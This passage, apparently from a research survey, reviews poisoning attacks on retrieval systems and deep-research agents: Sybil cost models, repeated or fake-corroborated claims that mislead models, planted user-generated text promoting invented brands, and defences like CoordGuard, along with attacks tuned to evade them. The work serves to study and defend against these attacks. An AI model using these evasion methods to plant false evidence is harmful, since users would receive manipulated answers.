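A gate doesn't make Sybils impossible. In the words of Tertulino and colleagues, a fake identity then costs as much as "deceiving or corrupting the issuer", instead of almost nothing. A simple cost model shows how much this helps:

cost of attack = the smaller of n × (c + a) and h

Here n is the number of Sybils the attacker needs, c is the cost of creating one, a is the cost of ageing it until the system trusts it, and h is the cost of hijacking one source the system already trusts. The model assumes one hijacked source is enough.

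The prices in this example are invented. Three honest sites name Altman, and every site has one vote, so the attacker needs four Sybils. Each costs $15 to create, so the attack costs $60 without an age requirement. If the operator counts only sites that are at least two years old, and hosting and filling each site for that time costs $85, the total rises to $400. Adding an identity check that costs $1,000 per site to deceive would raise it to $4,400.

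Now suppose that the operator always accepts an answer from the company's official site, and that an attacker can take over that site for $1,500. Raising the price of a Sybil above $375 brings no further benefit, because four Sybils would then cost more than taking over the site. The operator would do better to protect the official site or to require confirmation from a second trusted source.

Different defences affect different parts of the formula. Voting raises n, but only in proportion to the number of honest sources that answer the question, so in a data void n is 1 and the attacker pays for a single site. Age requirements raise a, but an attacker can age a hundred sites at once, so extra sites add to the cost without lengthening the two-year wait. Identity checks mainly raise c, and signatures do the same if the operator limits which keys it accepts.

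An attacker can also reuse the same sites. If four Sybils cost $400 in total and support false answers to 100 questions, the attack costs $4 per question. But reuse gives a system that looks for repeated cooperation more evidence, so the attacker may eventually have to replace the sites.

h can be much lower than the price of breaking into a server. If a university lets anyone upload a PDF, planting a false page there costs almost nothing, and a gate that admits the university's domain also admits that page. An operator can avoid this by trusting particular sections of a site, or particular authors, instead of the whole domain.

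When each source has one vote, a single hijacking may not be enough. With three honest sites, the attacker would have to take over two to win 2 to 1. That is still fewer than the four Sybils the attacker would need to outvote all three, because each hijacking removes a true vote as well as adding a false one.

### Who loses reach

Honest sources must also pay to create an identity and maintain it until it is old enough to be trusted, often with less money than an attacker has. TrustRank gave accurate new sites a score of zero if no trusted site linked to them. The newer defences have the same problem in different forms.

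With the health weights above, a page of unknown type needs 2.7 times the relevance of a peer-reviewed article to get the same score. A new patient organisation's page could therefore drop out of the top five even if its information is good. RAGShield goes further for legal and medical questions by requiring a trust level of at least 0.8. This excludes public comments, but also reports from the government's own auditors, which have a trust level of 0.6. A citizen who asks why an agency wrongly refuses claims would get an answer based only on laws, regulations and official publications such as the agency's own.

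Identity checks are a bigger problem for anonymous sources, who would have to give up their anonymity to pass them. A whistleblower, or a journalist in a country that punishes reporting, may have accurate information that no registered source is willing to publish. Encryption can hide a source's name from readers, but the authority that issues the credential would still have to know the name, and a government could force the authority to reveal it.

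Neither the source-weight test nor the RAGShield test measured how many correct answers are lost because they appear only on unknown sites. The loss is probably small for questions that many established sources answer and large for local or specialised ones. Attackers also do best on questions with few reliable sources, so a strict gate would block the most attacks on the same questions for which it removes the most useful information.

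How strict the gate should be depends on the question. A bank's support number has an official source, a wrong answer can lose the user money, and a blog adds little, so a strict gate makes sense. The opening hours of a small museum may appear only on a site that no authority has checked, and a wrong answer leads to a wasted trip. An operator could use unknown sites for such questions and tell the user that the information is unconfirmed.

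Tournesol's voting rule offers another compromise by capping the combined influence of all strangers instead of excluding them. A RAG system could similarly reserve one of its five places for a passage from an unknown source. However many Sybils an attacker created, they could fill only that place, but they might crowd out the honest newcomer it was meant for. One false passage can still mislead a model that reads all five together, so the operator would also have to mark the passage as unverified or have the model read it separately.

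## 2026: How models and search agents weigh repeated claims

In a RAG system without reliability scores, the reader model has to weigh conflicting claims itself, often with the site names alongside the passages. If models already give more weight to a government agency than to an anonymous account, users have some protection without any added defence.

### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given two tables about the same person, product or place that differed in only one fact, and had to choose between the two versions of that fact. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

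Kim is fictional, so the models could not know the answer from training. The sources, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, were also fictional, so the reputations of real newspapers and agencies could not affect the results. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because many models tended to choose an answer by its position.

They measured how much the names of the sources changed the probability of an answer A:

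source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when the 1986 table comes from a registry and the 1987 table from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker can exploit this by buying followers or inventing a circulation figure.

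An operator can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

The models also rarely declined to answer. In one test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

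### The same claim twice

The researchers then tested a government agency's claims against those of social media users, separating repetition by one account from agreement between two accounts. The table shows the average change in source preference compared with showing each claim once.

| How the social media claim appears | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift | Claim the models favoured |
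|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | social media |
| One account, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | social media |
| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | government |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, and whether the second copy came from a new account made little difference. When two accounts shared a single table, the models stayed with the government agency's claim, although the social media claim had as many sources as in the first row. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it.

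An attacker may not need Sybils to mislead an undefended reader, since one account that posts a claim twice does almost as well as two accounts. Removing exact duplicates would have prevented this in this case, because the repeated tables were identical. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this but note that duplicates are harder to remove from real documents.

The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference.

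### Training a model to ignore repeats

The same paper proposes a remedy based on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. It uses two versions of the model: a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns. Each training example also comes in two forms. The plain form has two conflicting tables, and the repeated form shows one of them twice. Training reduces

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

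where D measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's normal preferences close to the teacher's. The second makes the student answer the repeated form as the teacher answers the plain one. If the teacher gives 1986 a probability of 70% when each table appears once, the student should still give it about 70% when the 1987 table appears twice.

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, on conflicting claims from newspapers and private individuals. They then tested it on new fictional entities with government and social media sources. They also prompted it to consider credibility during the test.

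| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while 72.5% of the original preference remained. In the second row, it fell by 78.3% and the preference grew. Neither type of source appeared in the student's training, so the student had learned more than a rule about newspapers.

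These numbers measure the combined effect of the training and the prompt on one small model, which had to choose between two answers without writing out any reasoning. The remedy may work less well when repeated claims differ in wording. It could also overcorrect, since the student learned to give a second identical table almost no weight. That is right for a copy, but a model that treats every agreeing report this way would discard good evidence.

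### When repetition is evidence

Whether a model should follow a repeated claim depends on how the repeats came about. Suppose OpenAI's CEO is either Tim Cook or Sam Altman, both equally likely at first, and a typical report is right 80% of the time. A report naming Cook is four times as likely if he is the CEO as if he isn't (0.8/0.2), so it multiplies the odds for Cook by 4.

Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of the three copy the first, they would match it whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. The last column adds a conflicting report from a source that is right 95% of the time, which divides the odds for Cook by 19.

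| Reports naming Cook | Odds for Cook | Probability of Cook | Probability if the 95% source names Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% | 17% |
| Three independent | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 77% |
| One and two copies | 4 to 1 | 80% | 17% |

With these numbers, it is rational to side with three independent reports against the better source, but not with three copies. Two independent reports are not enough either, because they leave Cook at 46%.

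In practice, it is unknown whether reports are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them come from one original. The odds that a claim is true, given three agreeing reports, then fall from 64 to about 20. Four reports raise the odds slightly, to 21, but ten lower them to 9. Ten independent reports that are each right 80% of the time would all agree only about 11% of the time, so as the number of reports grows, complete agreement increasingly suggests a common origin. This assumes that the system would also see any reports that disagreed. Copies planted by an attacker deserve no weight, because the attacker would publish them whether or not the claim was true.

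Reports can also be partly independent. Suppose several reporters interview the same witness, who is right 80% of the time, and each reporter passes on the answer correctly 90% of the time. One report gives odds of 2.8 to 1 that the claim is true. A second matching report raises the odds to 3.8 and a third to 4.0, because the extra reports help to rule out a reporter's mistake. No number of reporters can push the odds above 4, because they all rely on the same witness.

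*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) criticises the common remedy of counting each source only once, because it discards the small amount of evidence that a second report from the same source adds. That loss is probably worth accepting to defend against Sybils, if the system can identify which reports share a source.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the tested models were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But it also found that unconfirmed claims about where information came from changed how much weight the information received. A Sybil could therefore benefit just by describing itself as an independent laboratory.

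### One edited page, many searches

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. The searches often lead back to the same few pages, so a false page can still make up a large share of what the agent reads.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users create the content. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each system retrieved some of these pages for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing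 the same kinds of product.

An attacker who adds text to such a page can therefore affect the answers to many questions without knowing their wording. The researchers simulated this by editing search results before the agent received them, so they posted nothing false online. They inserted about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business into one frequently retrieved page, three pages, or every retrieved page from one community, such as a Reddit forum.

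| System | Exposure: one page | Three pages | Whole community | Mentions when exposed: one page | Three pages | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 66% | 67% | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| STORM | 76% | 88% | 90% | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 79% | 86% | 38% | 42% | 23% |

The last three columns give the share of exposed runs in which the final report named the fictional product or business. Going from one poisoned page to three raised the share of all reports that named it from 31% to 41% for Co-STORM, from 37% to 46% for STORM and from 22% to 33% for OmniThink. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the increase came from the false text reaching the agent on more questions. For Co-STORM, most of it came from a higher success rate once the agent had seen the false text, possibly because the agent saw the claim more than once. OmniThink's result for a whole community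 shows that more poisoned pages don't always help the attacker.

In a further test with full Reddit threads, the false text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the words the agent retrieved, but 30% to 53% of exposed reports still named the product or business. Most of the queries asked for recommendations, so the agent only had to add the false name to a list of real ones, as with the cloned shops. The study did not test questions with one correct answer.

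Results also varied by topic. On alternatives to a roadside assistance club, 45% to 100% of exposed reports named the fictional service, compared with 0% to 30% for a fictional cryptocurrency investment. On 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports, mainly because only 22% of the runs were exposed.

The three systems are not a good guide to commercial products, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. The researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have required publishing false content, but they counted the agents' citations on the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so exposure may differ greatly between products.

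The researchers also tested several defences. Filters for unnatural text failed, as they had with PoisonedRAG, and the false text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts. Comparing the attacked reports with clean ones didn't help either, since the attack changed only a sentence or so. Blocking all user-written sites prevents attacks through those sites. The researchers say this harms quality, although Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the language model writes, and so misses the loss of first-hand experience.

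### From a bare claim to false corroboration

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten newer agents. The agents answered 120 questions in Chinese about consumer products, using a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages. The researchers added 770 false pages promoting 154 invented brands, or five pages per brand, in three versions:

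- Level 1 is a bare claim, for example in a personal post recommending the brand.
- Level 2 puts the same claim into a plausible buying guide, ranking or review.
- Level 3 adds apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback spread over several pages.

The agents first saw only page titles, web addresses and dates, then chose which pages to open. They had up to ten rounds of searching and reading. The table shows how often an agent that had seen an invented brand spoke well of it in the final answer, counting even mild praise such as "worth considering". The cautious prompt warned agents about fake brands and told them to look for independent evidence.

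| Agent | Standard prompt: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Cautious prompt: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 48% | 47% | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% | 11% | 24% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 50% | 61% | 34% | 48% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59% | 64% | 65% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 38% | 40% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
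| Qwen3.8 27B | 27% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 60% | 59% | 69% | 36% | 43% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53% | 68% | 65% | 27% | 37% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36% | 38% | 44% | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Average | 43% | 48% | 51% | 29% | 36% | 39% |

False corroboration helped the attacker on average, but even without it the claim worked 43% of the time with the standard prompt. The rates did not rise steadily for every agent. Only 64 of the 120 questions involved an invented brand, so a gap of five percentage points is about three answers.

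The number of false pages was the same at every level, so the study measured the effect of more convincing presentation, not of more sources. Separating the two effects would require conditions like those in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), where one attack uses a single fake authority and another uses three agreeing sources of different kinds.

Explicit reasoning helped both models that the researchers tested with and without it. With the standard prompt, it lowered the rate from 48% to 38% for Kimi K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8 27B. With the cautious prompt, agents made about 1.8 more searches or page visits per question, and another model, acting as judge, rated all ten agents' answers slightly less useful.

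### What the agents checked

Bi and colleagues counted a brand as checked only if the agent searched for independent evidence and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. With the standard prompt, this happened in about 2% of the exposed runs. The cautious prompt raised the rate to 17% at all three levels, so fewer checks can't explain why false corroboration was more successful.

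In the paper's tests with the cautious prompt, only 23 runs contained both an early acceptance of the brand and a later independent check, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. The paper concludes that checking rarely leads an agent to change its mind, but these results suggest that such checks work fairly well and are just rare. At level 3 there were only three cases, too few to show whether corroboration makes a check less effective.

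In one of three example runs with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a user asked which of three children's shoe brands to buy. Two of the brands were invented. The agent searched for all three, opened what looked like media comparisons of the invented brands, and called this information reliable. It found nothing about the third brand, Nanga, and declined to assess it. The attacker's pages had made the invented brands look better documented than the real one.

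In another run, with the cautious prompt, the agent noticed that its information about an invented brand came from an encyclopedia anyone can edit and a promotional article with garbled phrases. It found no official website, company record or independent test and treated the evidence as insufficient. In the third run, the agent looked for complaints and safety inspections of an invented power-bank brand. It found none and correctly added that a lack of complaints did not show that the brand was reliable.

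### Whether more searching helps

Each extra search gives the attacker another chance. If each search independently has a 10% chance of returning a poisoned page, ten searches have a 65% chance of returning at least one. The results for the three deep-research systems fit this pattern. STORM retrieved 28 pages per question, compared with 13 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink, and was also the most exposed to a single poisoned page. The systems differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

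Searching can also help once an agent has seen the false pages. Bi and colleagues compared their normal set-up with one in which the agent searched once, received the full text of the top pages and had to answer. Both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B recommended fewer invented brands when they searched over several rounds, even when the researchers counted only questions on which the agent saw false pages in both versions. But the agents became little better at recognising manipulated evidence. They may simply have found more real brands to recommend.

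If that explanation is right, the benefit depends on the question. Someone who asks for a good sunscreen can get an answer from many honest pages, but a question about whether an invented brand is reliable leads into a data void, where every page about the brand belongs to the attacker. Searching for the name again returns more of the attacker's pages, and an agent that treats each new page as independent becomes more confident with every search.

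Following links from a false page is even less likely to help. *EcoGEO* (2026) studies an attack in which the first page about a product links to reviews and other pages that describe it consistently. An agent that follows these links to check the first page reaches only more of the attacker's pages.

A better check is to look somewhere the attacker can't easily publish, such as a company register or a regulator's list of approved products. An invented brand won't be there, but its absence is stronger evidence when the list is more complete. A missing entry divides the odds that a brand is genuine by 20 if the list contains 95% of genuine brands, but only by 2 if it contains half of them. With the less complete list, an agent that rejects every unlisted brand would also reject half of the genuine ones.

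## July to October 2026: Differently worded fakes and the detection of coordination

An agent can check a doubtful claim in a register that the attacker can't edit, but many questions have no such register, and the system must then rely on the retrieved passages alone. Two studies from the second half of 2026 examine whether these passages contain signs that one person wrote them, even when the wording varies.

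### Six passages with one false answer

In July 2026, Lee and Kim described a benchmark of 2,982 groups of passages, which they call polymorphic Sybils. Each group has six differently worded passages that support the same false answer to one question. The questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A small Llama model wrote the passages, and a larger Qwen model checked that they supported the false answer. The passages have no sites or accounts attached, so the benchmark tests differences in wording, not separate identities.

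Lee and Kim measured the overlap in wording between two passages by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" and "OpenAI is run by its chief executive, Tim Cook" share four words out of twelve, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap in the benchmark is 0.32. For comparison, they also made groups of six near-identical copies for 500 of the questions.

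The word-overlap filter, with a threshold of 0.60, caught all the copied groups and none of the varied ones. This result follows almost directly from how the benchmark was built, because an earlier step had discarded varied groups with more overlap than that. But an attacker can apply the same test to fakes before publishing them.

Comparing embeddings works better, because passages that make the same claim have similar vectors even if they share few words, but it is difficult to choose the similarity threshold.

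| Similarity needed to flag | Copied groups caught | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row is a worse compromise than it looks, because ten passages form 45 pairs. If all ten were honest and on the same topic, and the pairs were independent, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would flag at least one pair 56% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, it would almost always flag at least one.

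### Correct, hijacked, abstained or just wrong

Lee and Kim sort every answer into one of four categories. If someone asks who OpenAI's CEO is and the attacker wants the answer to be "Tim Cook", "Sam Altman" is correct, "Tim Cook" is a hijack, "Unknown" is an abstention, and "Bill Gates" is what they call drift, a wrong answer that nobody planted. The attack success rate counts only hijacks.

To see how the reader, Qwen2.5 72B, handles conflicting evidence, they fixed the context at six poisoned passages, two that support the correct answer and two others from the search results. The table shows the results for the 500 questions with both kinds of group.

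| Outcome | Six copies | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Hijacked | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Abstained | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The copies had a very low attack success rate, but the system answered even fewer questions correctly with them than with varied passages. An attacker who only wants to keep people from getting the right answer would do equally well with either.

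The low hijack rate for copies is surprising, because Schuster and colleagues found that models readily followed an exact repeat. But their models had to choose between two given answers, while the models here could abstain or name something else. Labelling errors may also have lowered the rate. Lee and Kim had to correct the recorded false answer for about a third of the groups in an earlier version of the benchmark, because the passages mostly supported a different one. If some copied groups still had the wrong label, hijacks in those groups would have counted as drift.

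Two readers with nearly the same attack success rate can also fail in different ways. Over the whole benchmark, with the same fixed mix of passages, Qwen2.5 72B gave the attacker's answer 21.2% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 21.0%. Qwen abstained on 36.0% of the questions and gave some other wrong answer (drift) on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%. For a user, an abstention is much less harmful than a confident error. Part of this gap comes from the test, because GPT-OSS ran out of space before finishing its answer on 14% to 23% of the questions, and the grading rule counted those as drift.

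With this mix of passages, Qwen2.5 72B still correctly answered 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. It was hijacked on 26%, abstained on 31% and gave other wrong answers to 12%.

### Why the rates are so far below PoisonedRAG's

When the six passages had to compete for places in the top ten, the five readers gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of the questions, whereas PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88% to 97% of Natural Questions. Several differences between the experiments help explain the gap.

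The most important difference is probably the attacker's share of the context. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. In Lee and Kim's, an average of about four out of ten were, and for 90% of the questions the context also included a passage that supported the correct answer.

The readers could also abstain. The prompt included an example with the answer "Unknown", and the readers abstained on 20% to 46% of the questions even without an attack. The poisoned passages were probably weaker too because, unlike PoisonedRAG's, they weren't selected for their ability to mislead a model. In a manual check of 100 groups, 76 met a strict standard for supporting the false answer. On those 76, the hijack rate was 3.6 points higher on average.

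When grading, Lee and Kim required the whole answer to match, while Zou and colleagues looked for the attacker's answer anywhere in the output. A looser rule raised clean accuracy by 5 to 13 points but changed the share of correct answers that turned into hijacks by at most two points.

The lower rates therefore don't show that varied wording weakens an attack or that readers have become more resistant to it. In the direct comparison, varied wording produced almost six times the hijack rate of copies, although the test used only one reader.

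### When the coalition wins the vote

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested such passages against a defence that counts votes. For each question, they wrote three differently worded passages with the same false answer. They added these to 50 honest passages from a keyword search, and a retriever picked the best five. At least one of the three reached the top five for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%. The main reader model was Qwen2.5 7B.

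RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which both take a separate answer from each passage, had identical results. The attack succeeded on 22.8% of the questions with one poisoned passage in the context, 51.9% with two, and 59.1% with three, which is about the rate without any defence. Two poisoned passages out of five can determine the final answer if they agree, because the other three often give different answers or none at all.

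The two defences gave the same answer to every question because Li and colleagues used short answers and treated any two different answers as a contradiction. The largest set of passages without a contradiction was therefore the largest group with the same answer, which would also win a vote. They point out that the full methods are not identical and would give different results on longer answers.

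This also leaves unclear whether ReliabilityRAG's use of search rank played any role. In the published method, rank breaks ties, and with five passages ties should be common. The two defences could agree on every question only if they broke ties in the same way, so either both used rank or neither did. The description of the test doesn't mention rank. Using it might not have helped much, because the ranking came from a retriever that measures relevance, and the attacker's passages are relevant by design. With three false passages out of five, ReliabilityRAG would fail in any case.

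*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for the two defences. On Natural Questions, with the same Qwen reader and five poisoned passages per question, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions against RobustRAG and 70% against ReliabilityRAG. On MS-MARCO, it succeeded on 69% against RobustRAG and 57% against ReliabilityRAG. In both studies, neither defence stopped a coalition of this size.

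### How CoordGuard finds a group

CoordGuard, the cluster filter that Li and colleagues propose, looks for a group of passages that are close both to the question and to each other. It doesn't require the right answer or any examples of poisoned text.

In the following example, passages 1, 2 and 3 name Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, while passages 4 and 5 are honest. Their similarities to the question are 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. For each pair of passages i and j, CoordGuard calculates an affinity W:

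W = similarity of i and j × the smaller of their similarities to the question

Taking the smaller number gives two passages a high affinity only if both are relevant. Two near-identical pages about Apple's shops would get a low affinity because neither is about OpenAI.

What counts as a high affinity differs between questions, so CoordGuard compares each pair's affinity with those of the other pairs in the same context. It subtracts the median affinity and divides by the median distance from that median, which gives a normalised value Z.

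| Pair | Similarity to each other | Smaller similarity to the question | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 3 with 1 or 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 1.5 |
| 4 with 1, 2 or 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| 5 with 1, 2 or 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −1.0 |

The median of the ten affinities is 0.56, and the median distance from it is 0.14. Passages 1 and 2 therefore get (0.81 − 0.56)/0.14 = 1.8.

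CoordGuard connects two passages if Z is above 1. Here it connects 1, 2 and 3 with each other and leaves 4 and 5 on their own. A group needs at least two connected passages. If there are several groups, the one with the highest score counts:

score = average similarity within the group × average similarity to the question × ln(1 + number of passages)

This group's score is 0.90 × 0.88 × ln 4 ≈ 1.10. In the simplest version, CoordGuard always removes the highest-scoring group, so the reader receives only passages 4 and 5.

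The gated version removes the group only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from questions that nobody has attacked. Suppose 9 of 500 such scores are at least 1.10. The group's score of 1.10 is then in the top 2%, since (9 + 1)/(500 + 1) ≈ 0.02, and a gate set to act on the top 10% would remove the group. On ordinary questions that resemble those used for calibration, such a gate acts about 10% of the time.

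### What the filter costs

Always removing the group lowered the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7% of the exposed questions. Clean accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A gate set to act on about a fifth of unattacked questions kept clean accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack then succeeded on 33.1% of the exposed questions. (The gate used a different embedding model, with which always filtering gave 21.1% and a clean accuracy of 25.4%.)

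The loss of accuracy is large because the simple version finds a group to remove in 90% of unattacked questions. On average, it deletes about half of the five passages. Part of the protection comes from which passages it deletes. The attack succeeded on 14% of the questions when CoordGuard chose the passages to remove, compared with 47% when Li and colleagues removed the same number at random.

Lee and Kim's four outcomes are useful here too, because a defence can look better than it is when judged only by attack success. Of the questions on which the attack had succeeded, the system still gave the attacker's answer to 12% after CoordGuard's filtering, the correct answer to only 21%, and a different wrong answer to 61%. It abstained on the remaining 6%. Overall accuracy under attack rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%.

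Li and colleagues therefore tried refilling the empty places with lower-ranked passages from the word search. The share of correct answers on these questions rose from 21% to 40%. On unattacked questions where the filter had deleted a group, refilling raised accuracy above the level without a filter, from 21.9% to 27.9%. The replacements were certain to be unpoisoned in this set-up, because the researchers had added the attacker's passages to the candidates and not to the collection. Another version kept one passage from the deleted group and took the replacements from the retriever's ranking. This brought poisoned passages back, and the attack succeeded about 45% of the time.

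In a more realistic test, the attacker's passages were part of the collection and the word search had to retrieve them first, so only 76.6% of the questions were exposed. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 51.3% of the exposed questions, or about 39% of all targeted questions, compared with 55% in the main test. The simple version of CoordGuard lowered the success rate among exposed questions to 17.8%. The gate lowered it to 33.3%, with a clean accuracy of 29.1%. The voting defences had a higher attack success rate (41.7%) and a lower clean accuracy (21.6%) than the gate.

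All the readers in these tests had between seven and nine billion parameters. Qwen2.5 7B answered only a third of the questions correctly without an attack, so a larger model that has learned more of the answers could behave quite differently. The newer Qwen3.5 9B gave similar results to Qwen2.5 7B. The whole check takes about 33 milliseconds per question, so computing time is not an obstacle.

### One passage, five passages and careful attackers

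CoordGuard is weakest against a single poisoned passage because there is no other poisoned passage to group it with. The table shows this for the test in which Li and colleagues varied only the number of poisoned passages.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not reported |
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
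| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The reader gave the "attacker's" answer 6.4% of the time even when it saw no poisoned passage, because the false answers are plausible mistakes. CoordGuard brought the rate down almost to this level when there were two or three poisoned passages. It also more than halved the rate when there was only one, probably because a relevant false passage is often grouped with honest ones and removed with them.

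A larger coalition also causes problems. When the attacker wrote five passages for a context of five, the attack succeeded on 38.3% of the questions despite the filter. The normalisation is a likely reason, because CoordGuard looks for pairs that stand out from the rest, and poisoned pairs don't stand out when nearly every passage is poisoned. Retrieving 20 passages reduced attack success to 10.3%, but the simple version then deleted almost 16 of them on average, and clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

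The researchers also tried several attacks designed with the filter in mind. The next table shows the success rates for the simple version.

| Attack | No defence | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen for a low group score | 59% | 22% |
| Chosen for a low score and for misleading the reader | 74% | 23% |
| Passages written to be less similar to each other | 55% | 29% |
| Same false answer with conflicting supporting facts | 68% | 14% |

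In the last attack, three passages might all name Cook as CEO but disagree about when and how he got the job. Such passages misled the undefended reader more often than the standard attack did, perhaps because they looked more independent. CoordGuard still grouped them because they were all about the same person, company and question. It measures whether passages share a subject close to the question and doesn't check whether their accounts agree.

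The gate is easier to evade than the simple version. Under a strict setting that acts on only the top 5% of ordinary scores, the gate acted on 33% of attacked questions, but only 13% when the attacker chose low-scoring passages, and the attack then succeeded about half the time. Nobody has yet tested an attacker who optimises passages against the complete system, including the retriever, filter and reader.

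### Earlier filters under the same attack

CoordGuard is one of several defences that use the relationships between passages. Li and colleagues tested four others against the same coordinated attack.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes the suspicious one if its passages are tightly packed. A check on word overlap protects honest passages in the same cluster as a single false one. In a second stage, the language model writes down what it learned in training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and chooses which to rely on. Much of the protection against a single false passage comes from this stage. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 51% of the time without a defence, 40% after the first stage and 11% after both. The second stage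 is less useful when the model can't answer unaided, which is often the reason for retrieving documents.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the opposite assumption to CoordGuard's. They expect a false passage to resemble the question but not the honest passages, so it should be isolated. GRADA connects similar passages and spreads scores along the connections, as PageRank does with links. In the best version, it also subtracts a penalty for closeness to the question:

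connection = similarity of i and j − α × (similarity of i to the question + similarity of j to the question)

If the result is negative, the connection is 0. With GPT-3.5 as the reader, this method cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 56% to 3%. But Zheng and colleagues inserted only one false passage per question, because otherwise all the retrieved passages would have been poisoned. Several false passages that resemble each other can raise each other's scores, like the pages of a link farm.

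*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also looks for tight clusters, but removes a passage only if a second check flags it too. In this check, a language model extracts the people, things and relationships in the passage and compares them with those in a few verified documents. A later step checks the remaining passages for contradictions.

BiRD, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses each retrieved passage as a new search query. If a passage is part of a coalition, searching with it tends to bring back the other members in much the same order as the original question did. BiRD measures the agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and calculates

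score = relevance to the question / (1 − agreement)

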